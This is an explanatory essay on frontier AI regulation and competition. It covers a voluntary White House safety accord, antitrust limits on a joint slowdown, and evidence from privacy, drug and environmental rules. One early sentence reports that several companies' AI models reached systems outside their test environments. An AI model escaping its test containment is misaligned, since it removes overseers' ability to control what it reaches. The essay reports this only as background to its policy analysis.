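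On paper, the accord goes beyond California's law, which doesn't require an outside audit. But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

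The accord is weak evidence that the companies compete on safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments, so the industry shared an embarrassing problem, and the president wanted a public response. Because all six companies signed the same text, none can use it to stand out to recruits. They may still compete on how well they carry it out. The White House task force's deadline of 31 December for hiring outside auditors will be an early test, although a company can hire a lenient auditor without breaking the law.

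None of the four layers limits the speed of development, and a limit on speed is the part of Amodei's plan that most disadvantages a leading company. The accord also doesn't bind developers that didn't sign it, such as Amazon, Microsoft or the Chinese laboratories.

Opinions on self-regulation differ. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) discusses a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that the White House and some leading companies released. He considers it a positive step in many ways, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler wants to ensure that the laboratories' decisions serve the public interest.

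### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. If they used those meetings to agree on a slower pace, they could end up in court. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central American antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts apply it in two ways. They treat the most blatant agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, so companies can't defend them by pointing to good effects. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

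A joint pause is a hard case under antitrust law because a court could easily see it as a restriction on output, one of the main things the Sherman Act exists to prevent. A company that copies a rival's safety policy on its own initiative doesn't run this risk because it hasn't made an agreement. Antitrust law therefore doesn't hinder the race to the top, and is an obstacle mainly when companies want to act together.

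It is not always obvious whether a company is acting alone or making an agreement with a competitor. OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Stopping would be OpenAI's own decision, but the other project would presumably have to accept the help, and Felstead thinks this could turn the promise into an illegal agreement to restrict output.

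Good intentions are not much of a defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act doesn't let an industry restrict competition on the grounds that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to wait because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

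Companies face less antitrust risk when they cooperate on research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint projects under the rule of reason. It also limits damages to the actual loss, whereas antitrust plaintiffs can normally collect three times that amount. But the statute expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a joint pause.

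Legal uncertainty may discourage even lawful cooperation. The government added to that uncertainty in December 2024, when it withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already public, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain the limit. The Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to share some safety information through it. Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), argues that laboratories could cooperate more deeply by working together directly, through shared computing power for safety tests or binding commitments.

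AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Law360 reported the administration's response under the title *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A moat, in business slang, is whatever keeps competitors out. Critics on the other side of politics are just as suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

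*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that earlier in the year senators secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation.

How much such an exemption would achieve depends on its wording. Felstead proposes amending the research statute to allow restrictions on output that demonstrably reduce a risk. The restrictions would have to be temporary, open to review, and triggered by a specific event, such as the discovery of a dangerous new capability. This would permit an emergency pause but probably not a standing agreement to develop more slowly. He also suggests copying a 2015 law that exempts companies when they share information about cyber threats. That would let developers warn each other about dangerous behavior in their AI systems, but not agree to stop development.

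Most antitrust specialists seem to want less than an exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), members of a politically varied panel most often opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from the enforcement agencies. Companies can already ask the Justice Department how it views a particular plan, and the department responds with a "business review letter". One panelist warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought the major developers' incentives had already failed to keep the public safe, and wanted regulation in advance instead.

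A statute that set the length of a wait would avoid most of the antitrust problem, but the problem would return if the companies met to settle details the statute left to them.

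## Did privacy law and drug approval favor larger firms?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the US drug amendments of 1962 each imposed nearly the same new duties on large and small firms. Neither law had a coverage threshold like California's, though the GDPR excuses many firms with fewer than 250 employees from some record-keeping. Economists have studied how both laws affected firms of different sizes.

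The GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. Firms must limit the personal data they handle, keep it secure and have a legal basis for using it, such as consent. People can ask to see, correct or delete data about themselves. The law covers any company that serves people in the EU, wherever it is based, and fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger. Some compliance costs are fixed, such as a data protection officer's salary, while others grow with the amount of data.

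### Which suppliers websites kept

Websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors and host videos. Many vendors receive visitors' personal data, and each one that does adds to a website's legal risk. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used, once just before the law took effect and 13 more times by early December. Each time, their software opened the homepages as if from France and listed the outside companies that the browser contacted.

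They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the vendors' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred vendors with equal shares scores 100.

| Measure | Just before the law | One week after | December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Concentration, all vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
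| Advertising vendors per website | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Concentration, advertising vendors | 348 | 436 | 367 |

Within a week, websites had dropped about 15% of their vendors, and concentration had risen by 17%. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. In social media, websites making the same choice kept Facebook 87% of the time. Google's share of all links between websites and vendors rose from 28.8% to 31.9%. Concentration fell among vendors other than Google and Facebook.

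Google and Facebook still lost customers. The share of websites using Google Analytics fell from 78% to 72%, and Facebook's reach fell from 50% to 45%. But the law improved both companies' position against their rivals, so these losses alone are a misleading measure of how it affected them.

Johnson and colleagues had no good comparison group, because websites outside Europe also have European visitors and may have changed their practices too. They therefore compared websites before and after the law took effect, and they trust the first week's results most because other trends had little time to affect them. By December, websites used as many vendors as before the law, and overall concentration had returned to its earlier level, though it remained higher in advertising.

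The effect may have faded because regulators didn't enforce the law, issuing no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Websites dropped vendors again, and concentration rose again, when the industry revised its consent system in autumn 2020 and when a French enforcement deadline arrived in spring 2021. Enforcement would therefore probably have made the first effect last longer. Peukert and Bechtold (2020), who followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months, also found that Google gained market share while most vendors lost it.

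### Why customers may prefer a large supplier

The websites chose which vendors to use, and the vendors' own compliance costs don't explain these results well. If fixed costs were the cause, many small vendors would have disappeared, but hardly any did. The largest vendor to withdraw completely from websites with mostly European visitors had served only 101 such sites.

Suppose a large vendor earns a website $100 a month and a small one earns it $10, and that sharing data with either adds $15 a month in expected legal costs. The website would still make $85 from the large vendor but lose $5 on the small one, so it drops the small one. The small vendor loses a customer even if complying with the law costs it nothing.

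The legal risk may also be lower with a large vendor. A website can't easily inspect how a vendor handles data, so it may treat size as a sign that the vendor has competent lawyers. Johnson and colleagues suggest that regulators may pursue a large vendor instead of the websites that use it. Convenience is a poor explanation for why websites kept Google and Facebook, because neither company had joined the industry's standard system for passing on visitors' consent, and keeping them took extra work. Concentration rose nearly as much on websites without a consent tool as on those with one, which suggests that the rise had little to do with visitors consenting more readily to names they knew, an effect other economists had predicted.

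Later work with a comparison group found smaller changes in mobile apps. Jin, Liu and Wagman (2024), in *The GDPR and SDK Usage In Android Mobile Apps*, counted the ready-made software components that app developers get from outside suppliers. Compared with apps offered only in the United States, apps offered only in five large European countries cut their use of components from suppliers other than Google by 1.3%, and apps offered in both places cut it by 6.3%. Less popular apps made most of the cuts, so the average user saw little change, except that users of apps offered in both places had 4% less exposure to minor suppliers. These estimates may be too low if American apps changed their practices too. Peukert and Bechtold found that even websites with audiences outside the EU used fewer vendors after the GDPR.

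### The apps that left and the apps that never came

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps disappeared in a typical quarter before the GDPR, and around 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when it took effect. By the end of 2018, the number on offer had fallen by about a third. New apps then arrived at about half the earlier rate.

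The apps that left together accounted for only about 3% of usage. The missing new apps were a greater loss. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the 47% fall in new apps overall. This suggests that developers could not easily predict which apps would succeed, and that the higher cost kept out many future successes along with the failures. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run, app users will lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps, not counting any gain in privacy.

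Janßen and colleagues also lacked a good comparison group. Within a year of the law, 42% of apps by EU developers had disappeared, as had between 38% and 50% of apps by developers in six countries outside the EU. They conclude that the law affected developers everywhere, although another worldwide cause could have produced the same pattern. Their explanation is still more convincing, because the number of disappearances jumped just as the law took effect, and apps that requested sensitive data were nearly twice as likely to leave as those that didn't. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs.

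The evidence on new apps is less clear, because releases began to fall in 2017, before the law took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or something else may have discouraged them. The study also counts apps, not companies, so it can't show whether large developers gained market share.

Johnson (2023) reviewed the wider literature in *Economic research on privacy regulation* and found that most studies reported harm to firms, including harm to competition. He also found some evidence that privacy improved.

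### Data costs by firm size

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) makes a better comparison, using seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare firms operating only in the EU with similar firms operating only in the United States. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data than the American ones and used 15% less computation.

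The researchers didn't see what firms spent on compliance, so they inferred it from the change in how firms combined data with computation. If the law raises the cost of data by a fraction λ, a firm's ratio of computation to data is multiplied by

(1 + λ)^σ,

where σ measures how easily the firm can use one in place of the other. They estimated σ at between 0.32 and 0.44 before the law, so firms could not do this easily. With σ at 0.4, a 20% rise in the cost of data raises the ratio by only about 8%. Working backward from the observed changes, the February 2026 revision of the study puts the average increase in the cost of data at 22%. The increase was 29% for the smallest fifth of firms by number of employees and 14% for the largest fifth.

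So the same rules raised costs by different amounts at different firms, even for costs that grow with a firm's use of data. The effect on competition is probably small, however, because data is a minor expense for most firms. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the law raised total variable production costs by about 0.6% for software firms, 0.2% for other service firms and 0.1% for manufacturers. If data makes up the same share of costs at small and large software firms, the difference in the increase between the smallest and largest is about 0.3% of production costs.

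The study omits fixed costs, such as paying a data protection officer, which would widen the gap. It also leaves out multinational firms, so it provides little evidence about companies like Google.

### The duty to prove that a drug works

From 1938, American companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and could sell it if the agency did not object within a fixed period. Congress tightened the law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Companies now needed "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled" studies that a drug did what they claimed, and could not sell it until the FDA approved it. The FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, so the new requirement to prove efficacy went well beyond the problem that prompted it.

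The economist Sam Peltzman assessed the amendments in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced about 40 drugs a year with a new active ingredient before the amendments and about 16 afterward. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the earlier years, based mainly on the size of the drug market. It predicted no such fall, and he attributed the whole difference to the amendments. He also found little evidence that they had reduced the proportion of ineffective drugs, and he estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

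Peltzman's study, like those of apps and websites, compared the years before and after a law, but other things also changed in 1962. New drug introductions had been falling since the late 1950s, perhaps because companies had already made the easier discoveries. Thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more cautious with or without the law. Peltzman also counted a minor variation on an existing drug the same as a breakthrough.

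*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, a 1978 paper by Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas, compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof of efficacy. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened anyway, American regulation roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, and the amendments caused only part of the American decline.

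Peltzman's conclusion about ineffective drugs has held up less well. He inferred drugs' worth largely from market behavior, reasoning that doctors would stop prescribing drugs that didn't work. But the FDA, with help from the National Academy of Sciences, reviewed the drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 2,225 products effective and 1,051 ineffective. Doctors had kept prescribing many of the ineffective ones for years.

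### Small and large drug companies

Thomas later separated the effects by company size in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990). After the amendments, small companies' research became far less productive. Large companies suffered much less, and the largest benefited overall because they gained more from weaker competition than they lost in research productivity. This resembles the case Salop and Scheffman described, in which a rule raises a large firm's costs but raises its rivals' costs more.

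Thomas's comparison of small and large companies is stronger evidence about the amendments than Peltzman's total. A general shortage of discoveries should have affected both groups alike, unless discoveries had also come to need larger laboratories. The comparison doesn't show that large companies sought the law to gain an advantage over small ones.

The FDA could have favored larger firms without being captured by them. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter showed in *Protection without Capture* (2004) that a regulator can end up favoring established producers simply because it learns about products as it reviews them. Like the websites choosing vendors, the FDA had to make decisions about companies it couldn't fully inspect.

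### Clinical trials as a competitive skill

The amendments made skill at running trials more valuable to drug companies. A company usually tests a new drug on a few volunteers for safety, then on a small group of patients to find a dose, and then in large trials against a placebo or an existing treatment. A mistake at any stage can cause a good drug to fail.

Suppose 50% of patients recover without a drug and 60% recover with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a company needs about 390 patients in each group. If it enrolls only 100 in each, its chance falls to about 30%, and it will probably abandon a drug that works. The number of patients needed depends on the size of the drug's effect, so a small company needs as large a trial as a big one does.

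Large companies could spread trial costs over more products and learn from each application. But small companies didn't have to become experts in trials and applications themselves. Many licensed promising drugs to larger companies. From the 1980s, a growing industry of contract research firms also ran trials for anyone who paid, which made trials easier to arrange but no less expensive.

Thomas argued in *Implicit Industrial Policy* (1994) that demanding rules could also strengthen a country's industry. He thought strict safety review in Britain helped drive out weak companies and pushed the rest toward drugs that could sell worldwide. France protected its companies, which ended up with many minor products that sold mainly at home. Britain and France also differed in how they set drug prices and funded research, so safety review can explain only part of the difference between their industries.

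### When approval makes claims believable

Approval can also increase demand. The legal scholar Ariel Katz argued in *Pharmaceutical Lemons* (2007) that patients and doctors have trouble telling good drugs from bad ones, so regulation can support innovation by making claims about good drugs credible. This is Leland's argument for minimum quality standards, applied to medicine.

Suppose a course of a working drug is worth $100 to a patient, but only half the drugs on the market work and nobody can tell which. Patients will pay up to $50. If approval raises the proportion that work to 95%, they will pay up to $95. A company that sells a million courses a year gains $45 million a year, easily enough to cover a $20 million trial. A company that sells 100,000 gains $4.5 million a year and would need more than four years of sales to recover the cost. Approval therefore helps makers of working drugs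 on the whole, but those with large sales benefit most.

Before 1962, a company could run a careful trial and advertise the results. But doctors had little time to check the statistics, and a rival could advertise a bad trial just as heavily. FDA review made honest evidence more valuable because the agency read the data and could refuse approval. It is hard to measure how much this raised demand for drugs, since medicine, insurance and incomes were changing at the same time.

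### What carries over to frontier AI

The GDPR's effect on customers' choices could easily recur in AI. A hospital or bank that has to answer for its AI system's mistakes may prefer a large developer with published audits and a big legal department. A coverage threshold doesn't prevent this and could make it worse, because a small developer that is exempt from an audit saves the cost but has no audit to show customers. Letting exempt developers volunteer for the same audit would help those that can afford it.

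Thomas's finding about small companies applies less directly to AI. Drug law required proof from every company because a small company's pill can poison as many people as a large company's. Existing state AI laws spare most start-ups that kind of burden. The most exposed developer is a challenger with revenue just above the threshold, particularly under a bill that requires approval before release.

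The GDPR studies and Thomas's also provide little evidence about competition among frontier developers. Most of the evidence compares large firms with small ones, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can all afford an audit. Differences in skill are likely to matter more among them, as they did among large drug companies that could all pay for trials. But drug companies and the FDA could largely agree on what a good trial looked like, while AI developers and evaluators have no comparably accepted test of whether a model is safe. Until they have one, a rule may reward developers for knowing what evaluators like to see, which established companies will usually know best.

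The increase in demand is also less certain for AI developers. Proof that a chatbot doesn't mislead customers could win sales for a developer, as proof of efficacy does for a drug company. But buyers have less reason to pay for proof that a model won't cause a catastrophe, because the harm would mostly fall on other people.

Delay would hurt AI developers more than it hurts drug companies. A patent can protect a successful drug for years after approval, so a company that loses a year to trials still has time to earn the money back. A frontier model may have only a few months before a rival matches it. A small developer whose review takes three months longer than a large rival's could lose most of the time in which it could charge a premium for its model, even if both followed the same rule and paid the same fee.

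## Did environmental rules weaken industries with foreign rivals?

Most of the privacy and drug studies lacked a good comparison group because each law changed the rules for nearly everyone at once. Pollution rules are easier to study because governments have set different limits in different places and years since the 1970s. Economists can compare a steel mill under strict rules with a similar mill under lenient ones. They have published hundreds of such studies, the largest body of evidence on whether rules make firms less competitive.

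The evidence mainly concerns the objection about foreign rivals and can't test whether equal rules are neutral. In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), Dechezleprêtre and Sato say that competitiveness is not an issue when two competing firms face identical regulation, and that researchers would then have no unregulated firm for comparison. The first claim doesn't account for the differences in size and skill described earlier.

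Economists have made two opposing predictions about the effects of unequal environmental rules. The pollution haven hypothesis is that strict rules raise costs and drive polluting production to places with laxer rules. The Porter hypothesis, named after the Harvard business professor Michael Porter, is that strict rules can make an industry more competitive.

### The Porter hypothesis

*The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes three versions of the hypothesis. The weak version is that well-designed environmental rules lead firms to innovate. The narrow version is that flexible rules do this more than prescriptive ones. Pollution taxes are flexible, as are performance standards, which set a required result and let firms choose how to reach it. The strong version is that firms often gain more from the innovation than the rules cost them.

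Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, argue that pollution is often wasted material or energy. One of their examples is Robbins, a Massachusetts jewelry company that faced closure for breaking its wastewater permits. An ordinary treatment plant would have cost about $500,000, but Robbins instead spent $220,000 on a system that purified and reused its water. The system saved over $115,000 a year, so it paid for itself in about two years, and the cleaner water improved the plating.

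Porter and van der Linde think that companies miss many chances to save money, whereas economists often assume that firms would already have taken them. They argue that managers have limited attention and incomplete information, and that organizations resist change. They cite a program in which the US Environmental Protection Agency advised companies that volunteered to review their lighting. Nearly 80% of the resulting projects paid for themselves within two years. This is good evidence that firms overlook savings, but the program was voluntary, so firms may need only advice, not regulation, to find them.

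Porter and van der Linde also expect strict rules to produce more innovation than lax ones. A firm can meet a lax limit by fitting a filter at the end of a pipe, while a strict limit may force it to redesign the whole process. They add that regulation "levels the transitional playing field", since no company can gain on its rivals by delaying investment in new technology while it is still expensive. Bores makes a similar argument for the RAISE Act.

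Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, replied that such savings are special cases, because firms would generally have made any profitable change already. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* gives their figures for 1992, when Americans spent $102 billion on pollution control and recovered an estimated $2 billion or less. The estimate may miss benefits such as better plating, but the true savings would have to be about 50 times as large to cover the cost. Porter and van der Linde's case studies can't show whether such savings are typical, because the two researchers picked successes and admitted that nobody had tabulated the savings broadly. One of their successes, a New Jersey dye plant that saved $740,000 a year, later closed.

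Ambec and colleagues describe several ways a rule could raise profits even if managers are not careless. In one, firms learn from one another. Suppose a cleaner machine costs its first user $3 million in mistakes and then saves $1 million a year. A firm that waits for a rival to make the mistakes gets the savings without the loss, so every firm waits. If a rule makes them all switch, each comes out ahead after three years.

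The best test of the whole chain of reasoning used an OECD survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven countries. Companies that faced stricter rules innovated more, which improved their business results, but the rules also directly hurt those results by a larger amount. The weak form of the hypothesis was therefore true of the companies surveyed, but the strong form was not.

### What happened to regulated industries

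Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed studies of what happened after rules took effect, leaving out forecasts. The table gives some of the main estimates they report. "Strict counties" are American counties that failed a federal air-quality standard.

| Outcome | Comparison | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | US industries whose pollution-control spending rose by 1%, 1977–86 | Net imports up 0.4% from Mexico and 0.6% from Canada |
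| Trade | Pairs of countries whose energy-price gap widened by 10%, 1996–2011 | Imports up 0.2% |
| Plant location | Strict and other counties in New York State, 1980–90 | 63% fewer plants relocating to strict counties |
| Investment abroad | US multinationals in strict counties, 1980s and 1990s | Foreign assets up 5.3%, foreign output up 9% |
| Employment | Strict and other counties, 1972–87 | About 590,000 fewer jobs, or 3.4% of US manufacturing employment |
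| Productivity | Polluting plants in strict and other counties, 1972–93 | 4.8% lower |
| Innovation | Firms in the EU carbon market and similar firms outside it | 30% more low-carbon innovation |

The trade effects are real but small. Differences in energy prices explained only 0.01% of the variation in trade between countries. Transport costs, the skills of local workers and the distance to customers mattered far more. Dechezleprêtre and Sato warn that averages understate the effect on "footloose" industries, which can move easily. The usual measure of strictness, spending on pollution control, also leaves out any firm that the rules forced to close.

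The studies disagree most about plant location. Comparisons between American states have often found no effect on new factories, whereas the comparison within New York State found a very large one. Dechezleprêtre and Sato suggest this is because neighboring places differ less in other respects. A company choosing between two adjoining counties finds similar workers, roads and customers in both, so pollution rules can determine where it builds. If it is choosing between New York and Mexico, many other differences may outweigh the rules.

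Some of the lost jobs probably moved to other counties, in which case the employment figure overstates the national loss. Suppose strict counties lose 100 jobs and other counties gain 60 of them. The gap between the two groups grows by 160 jobs, but the country loses only 40. The gap is still the right measure of the strict counties' relative disadvantage. If the lenient places had been abroad, the country would have lost all 100 jobs.

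Existing plants in counties with strict rules grew more slowly than plants elsewhere but were less likely to close, possibly because the rules were stricter for new plants and so protected old ones from competition. In the cement industry, the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act left running costs unchanged but added $5 million to $10 million to the cost of building a plant. Critics of AI regulation worry about a similar fixed cost.

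### Comparing plants under American air rules

The productivity estimate comes from Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson, who used 1.2 million yearly observations of American factories. The federal government judges each county's air separately for several pollutants. If a county fails the standard for one pollutant, local plants that emit it face much stricter rules. Whether a county fails depends partly on wind and rain, which have little to do with how well its factories are run, so comparing them with plants in other counties is reasonably fair.

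Greenstone and his co-authors found that total factor productivity fell by 4.8% at polluting plants in strict counties. Total factor productivity measures how much a plant produces from a given amount of labor, equipment and materials. In an earlier policy brief, Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2014) put the annual cost at about $21 billion, or 8.8% of average manufacturing profits. But they also note that estimates of the health benefits of the 1990 amendments are about a hundred times the earnings that displaced workers lost.

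Almost all of the fall in productivity came in a county's first year under the strict rules. Other researchers found that oil refineries around Los Angeles became less productive when their rules tightened, but after a few years were more productive than refineries elsewhere in the country. A study of 60,000 companies in 23 countries found that tighter rules raised productivity at the most productive firms and lowered it at the least productive, with all effects fading within five years. So even when every firm in an industry faces the same change, the more productive firms may gain on the others.

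### Do the gains exceed the costs?

Dechezleprêtre and Sato found strong evidence for the weak form of the Porter hypothesis, that environmental rules lead firms to innovate, but little for the strong form, that this innovation more than offsets the costs of complying. Some of the new research also replaces other research. Car companies that developed more electric and hybrid technology cut their work on combustion engines by almost as much, although firms in the EU carbon market showed no such trade-off.

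Cohen and Tubb (2018) combined over 2,000 estimates from 103 publications in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, and their results are more favorable to Porter's hypothesis. Positive effects on productivity or competitiveness were more common in studies of states, regions and countries than in studies of plants, firms and industries, though in both groups the most likely result was statistically insignificant. They consider this pattern consistent with the strong form of the hypothesis, in which strict but flexible rules raise a country's competitiveness over time.

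A country can gain while its regulated firms lose. Suppose an industry has four plants of equal size whose workers produce 60, 90, 100 and 110 units each, so average output per worker is 90. A rule closes the weakest plant and makes the others 5% less productive. The average rises to 95, although every plant is worse off. Something similar can happen between industries. After British Columbia introduced a carbon tax and returned the revenue to residents, total employment rose by 2% relative to other provinces. Employment fell by 30% in basic chemicals and rose by 16% in health care.

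But country-level comparisons are harder to trust. Governments may spare industries at risk from foreign competition, so an industry's success can shape its rules as well as the other way round. A statistically insignificant result also doesn't prove that the rules had no effect. If a study estimates a 2% loss with a margin of error of 3 percentage points, the true figure could be anything from a 5% loss to a 1% gain.

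*Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined 58 papers from around the world and found that environmental regulation generally increased green innovation. This supports the weak form of the hypothesis, but the study did not test whether firms became more competitive. It also reported support for the narrow form, yet found that direct government commands were the most consistent and effective kind of rule. Older American evidence also counts against the narrow form, because patenting fell sharply when tradable permits replaced two traditional systems of air regulation.

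### The EU carbon market

The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, covers about 12,000 power stations and industrial plants in 31 countries. The EU limits their total emissions and issues permits, each good for one tonne of carbon dioxide. A plant that emits more than its permits allow has to buy extra ones from a plant with permits to spare.

Plants below a certain capacity are exempt, and this gives researchers a comparison group. The OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* summarizes a 2018 study that matched regulated plants and firms with similar unregulated ones in the same country and industry. The researchers then calculated

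effect = (R₁ − R₀) − (U₁ − U₀),

where R is the average for the regulated group, U is the average for the unregulated group, and 0 and 1 mark the years before and after the system began. If regulated plants' emissions fell from 100 to 80 while unregulated plants' fell from 100 to 90, the effect would be a reduction of 10. The subtraction removes influences that hit both groups, such as a recession.

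The system cut emissions by an estimated 10% between 2005 and 2012. This estimate is somewhat imprecise. It comes from only 408 plants in four countries, and other versions of the calculation give 6% to 12%. The economic results cover 3,067 firms in 31 countries. They show no significant effect on employment or profits, while revenue rose by 7% to 18% and fixed assets by 6% to 10%. The researchers suggest that firms invested in cleaner equipment that also raised output per worker.

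Part of the increase probably came from companies charging customers for permits they had received free. Suppose a power station needs one permit for each megawatt-hour of electricity, and permits sell for €10. The station will add about €10 to its price per megawatt-hour even if it got the permit free, because it could have sold the permit instead of using it. The OECD thinks this probably explains why electricity and heat companies increased their return on assets.

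The comparison also omits the effect of higher electricity prices on unregulated firms. If these firms suffered too, the regulated ones look better than they should. Carbon cost only about €10 a tonne during the study period, and the OECD cautions that much higher prices could have different effects. *Do environmental and economic performance go together?* (Dechezleprêtre, Koźluk and colleagues, 2019) draws a similar conclusion from the wider research, that the rules economists have studied this way reduced pollution without weakening firms, but that there are only a handful of them and none is extremely strict.

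### Free permits and border charges

Europe's governments feared carbon leakage, in which production and its emissions move to places without a carbon price, so for years they gave exposed industries most of their permits free. A study of nearly 6,000 firms, described in Dechezleprêtre and Sato's brief, found that the permit system raised power companies' spending on materials and fuel by 5% to 8% but had no such effect on cement and steel makers. Those makers received most of their permits free, so it is not surprising that they lost little business to foreign rivals.

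The free permits that protected firms also led to smaller cuts in emissions. Plants with more free permits cut less, and those with more than they needed made no significant cuts. The OECD estimates that emissions would have fallen by about 25% instead of 10% if plants had received half as many free permits. In principle, free permits should not weaken the incentive to cut, since a plant can sell any it doesn't use, but firms seem to care less about missing a sale than about having to buy permits.

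The EU is introducing a carbon border adjustment mechanism, a charge on the carbon emitted in making certain imports. It is meant to replace free permits in the industries it covers. On 1 December 2026, negotiators reached a provisional deal to strengthen the mechanism, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026).

A border charge protects an industry only in its home market, while free permits also help it compete abroad. Suppose making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a permit to emit one tonne costs €80. With free permits for 90% of its emissions, a European steelmaker pays €16 per tonne of steel wherever it sells. With a border charge and no free permits, it pays €160. Importers pay €160 too, so the steelmaker has no disadvantage in Europe, but in other markets its foreign rivals pay nothing. The economists Christoph Böhringer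 and Knut Einar Rosendahl therefore warn that the charge could protect steel exporters less than free permits do, as Haas (2026) reports in *EU CBAM could offer less protection to steelmakers than free ETS allowances*.

Industry has fought to keep its free permits, which the Clean Air Task Force's *EU Emissions Trading System* (2026) values at tens of billions of euros a year. In July, the European Commission proposed letting companies keep them for longer, according to CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026). Neder of the campaign group Sandbag objects in *EU ETS amendments* (2026) that both the Commission's plan and a draft from the European Parliament's lead negotiator would increase free permits and make the system less ambitious.

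Politics makes these small effects harder to interpret. Dechezleprêtre and Sato suggest that companies may exaggerate the threat of foreign competition, and that governments may go easy on industries where the threat is real. Both are probably true. The studies therefore show that moderate rules with generous protection did little harm to exposed industries, but they provide much less evidence about strict rules without protection.

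### Customers who can switch at once

American steel, paper and oil-refining plants each spent about 1% of their sales on complying with environmental rules in 2005, and the average manufacturer spent 0.4%. Alexander put the direct cost of testing under current AI laws at about a thousandth of the cost of training a model. If he is roughly right, these laws are a lighter financial burden than the pollution rules that had little effect on trade.

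But a steel company can't move its mill, and its customers pay to ship whatever they buy from abroad. A business that uses an AI model over the internet can often switch to a foreign one within days, though many businesses won't send confidential data to a foreign supplier. It can also download an open-weight model immediately. AI is therefore closer to the industries that can relocate easily, whose results the averages obscure. The comparison between neighboring counties may be the most relevant, because the rules differed there but little else did.

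AI developers can't move as easily as their customers can. A large data center takes years to plan and build, and it needs chips and a lot of electricity. Like environmental rules for factories, an AI rule is more likely to affect where companies build their next data center than to make them abandon an existing one.

The timing of losses matters more for AI than for manufacturing. Economists are reassured that productivity falls mostly in the first year and often recovers, since a manufacturer can usually survive a bad year. But a frontier AI developer only months ahead of its Chinese rivals might not regain its lead. None of these studies measured the effect of a rule that delays one side in a race to develop a technology.

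Governments could copy some of Europe's protections. Paying for developers' safety audits would, like free permits, lower their costs in every market without making the audits less strict. Testing foreign models before sale, as discussed earlier, would work like a border charge and would not protect domestic developers' sales abroad.

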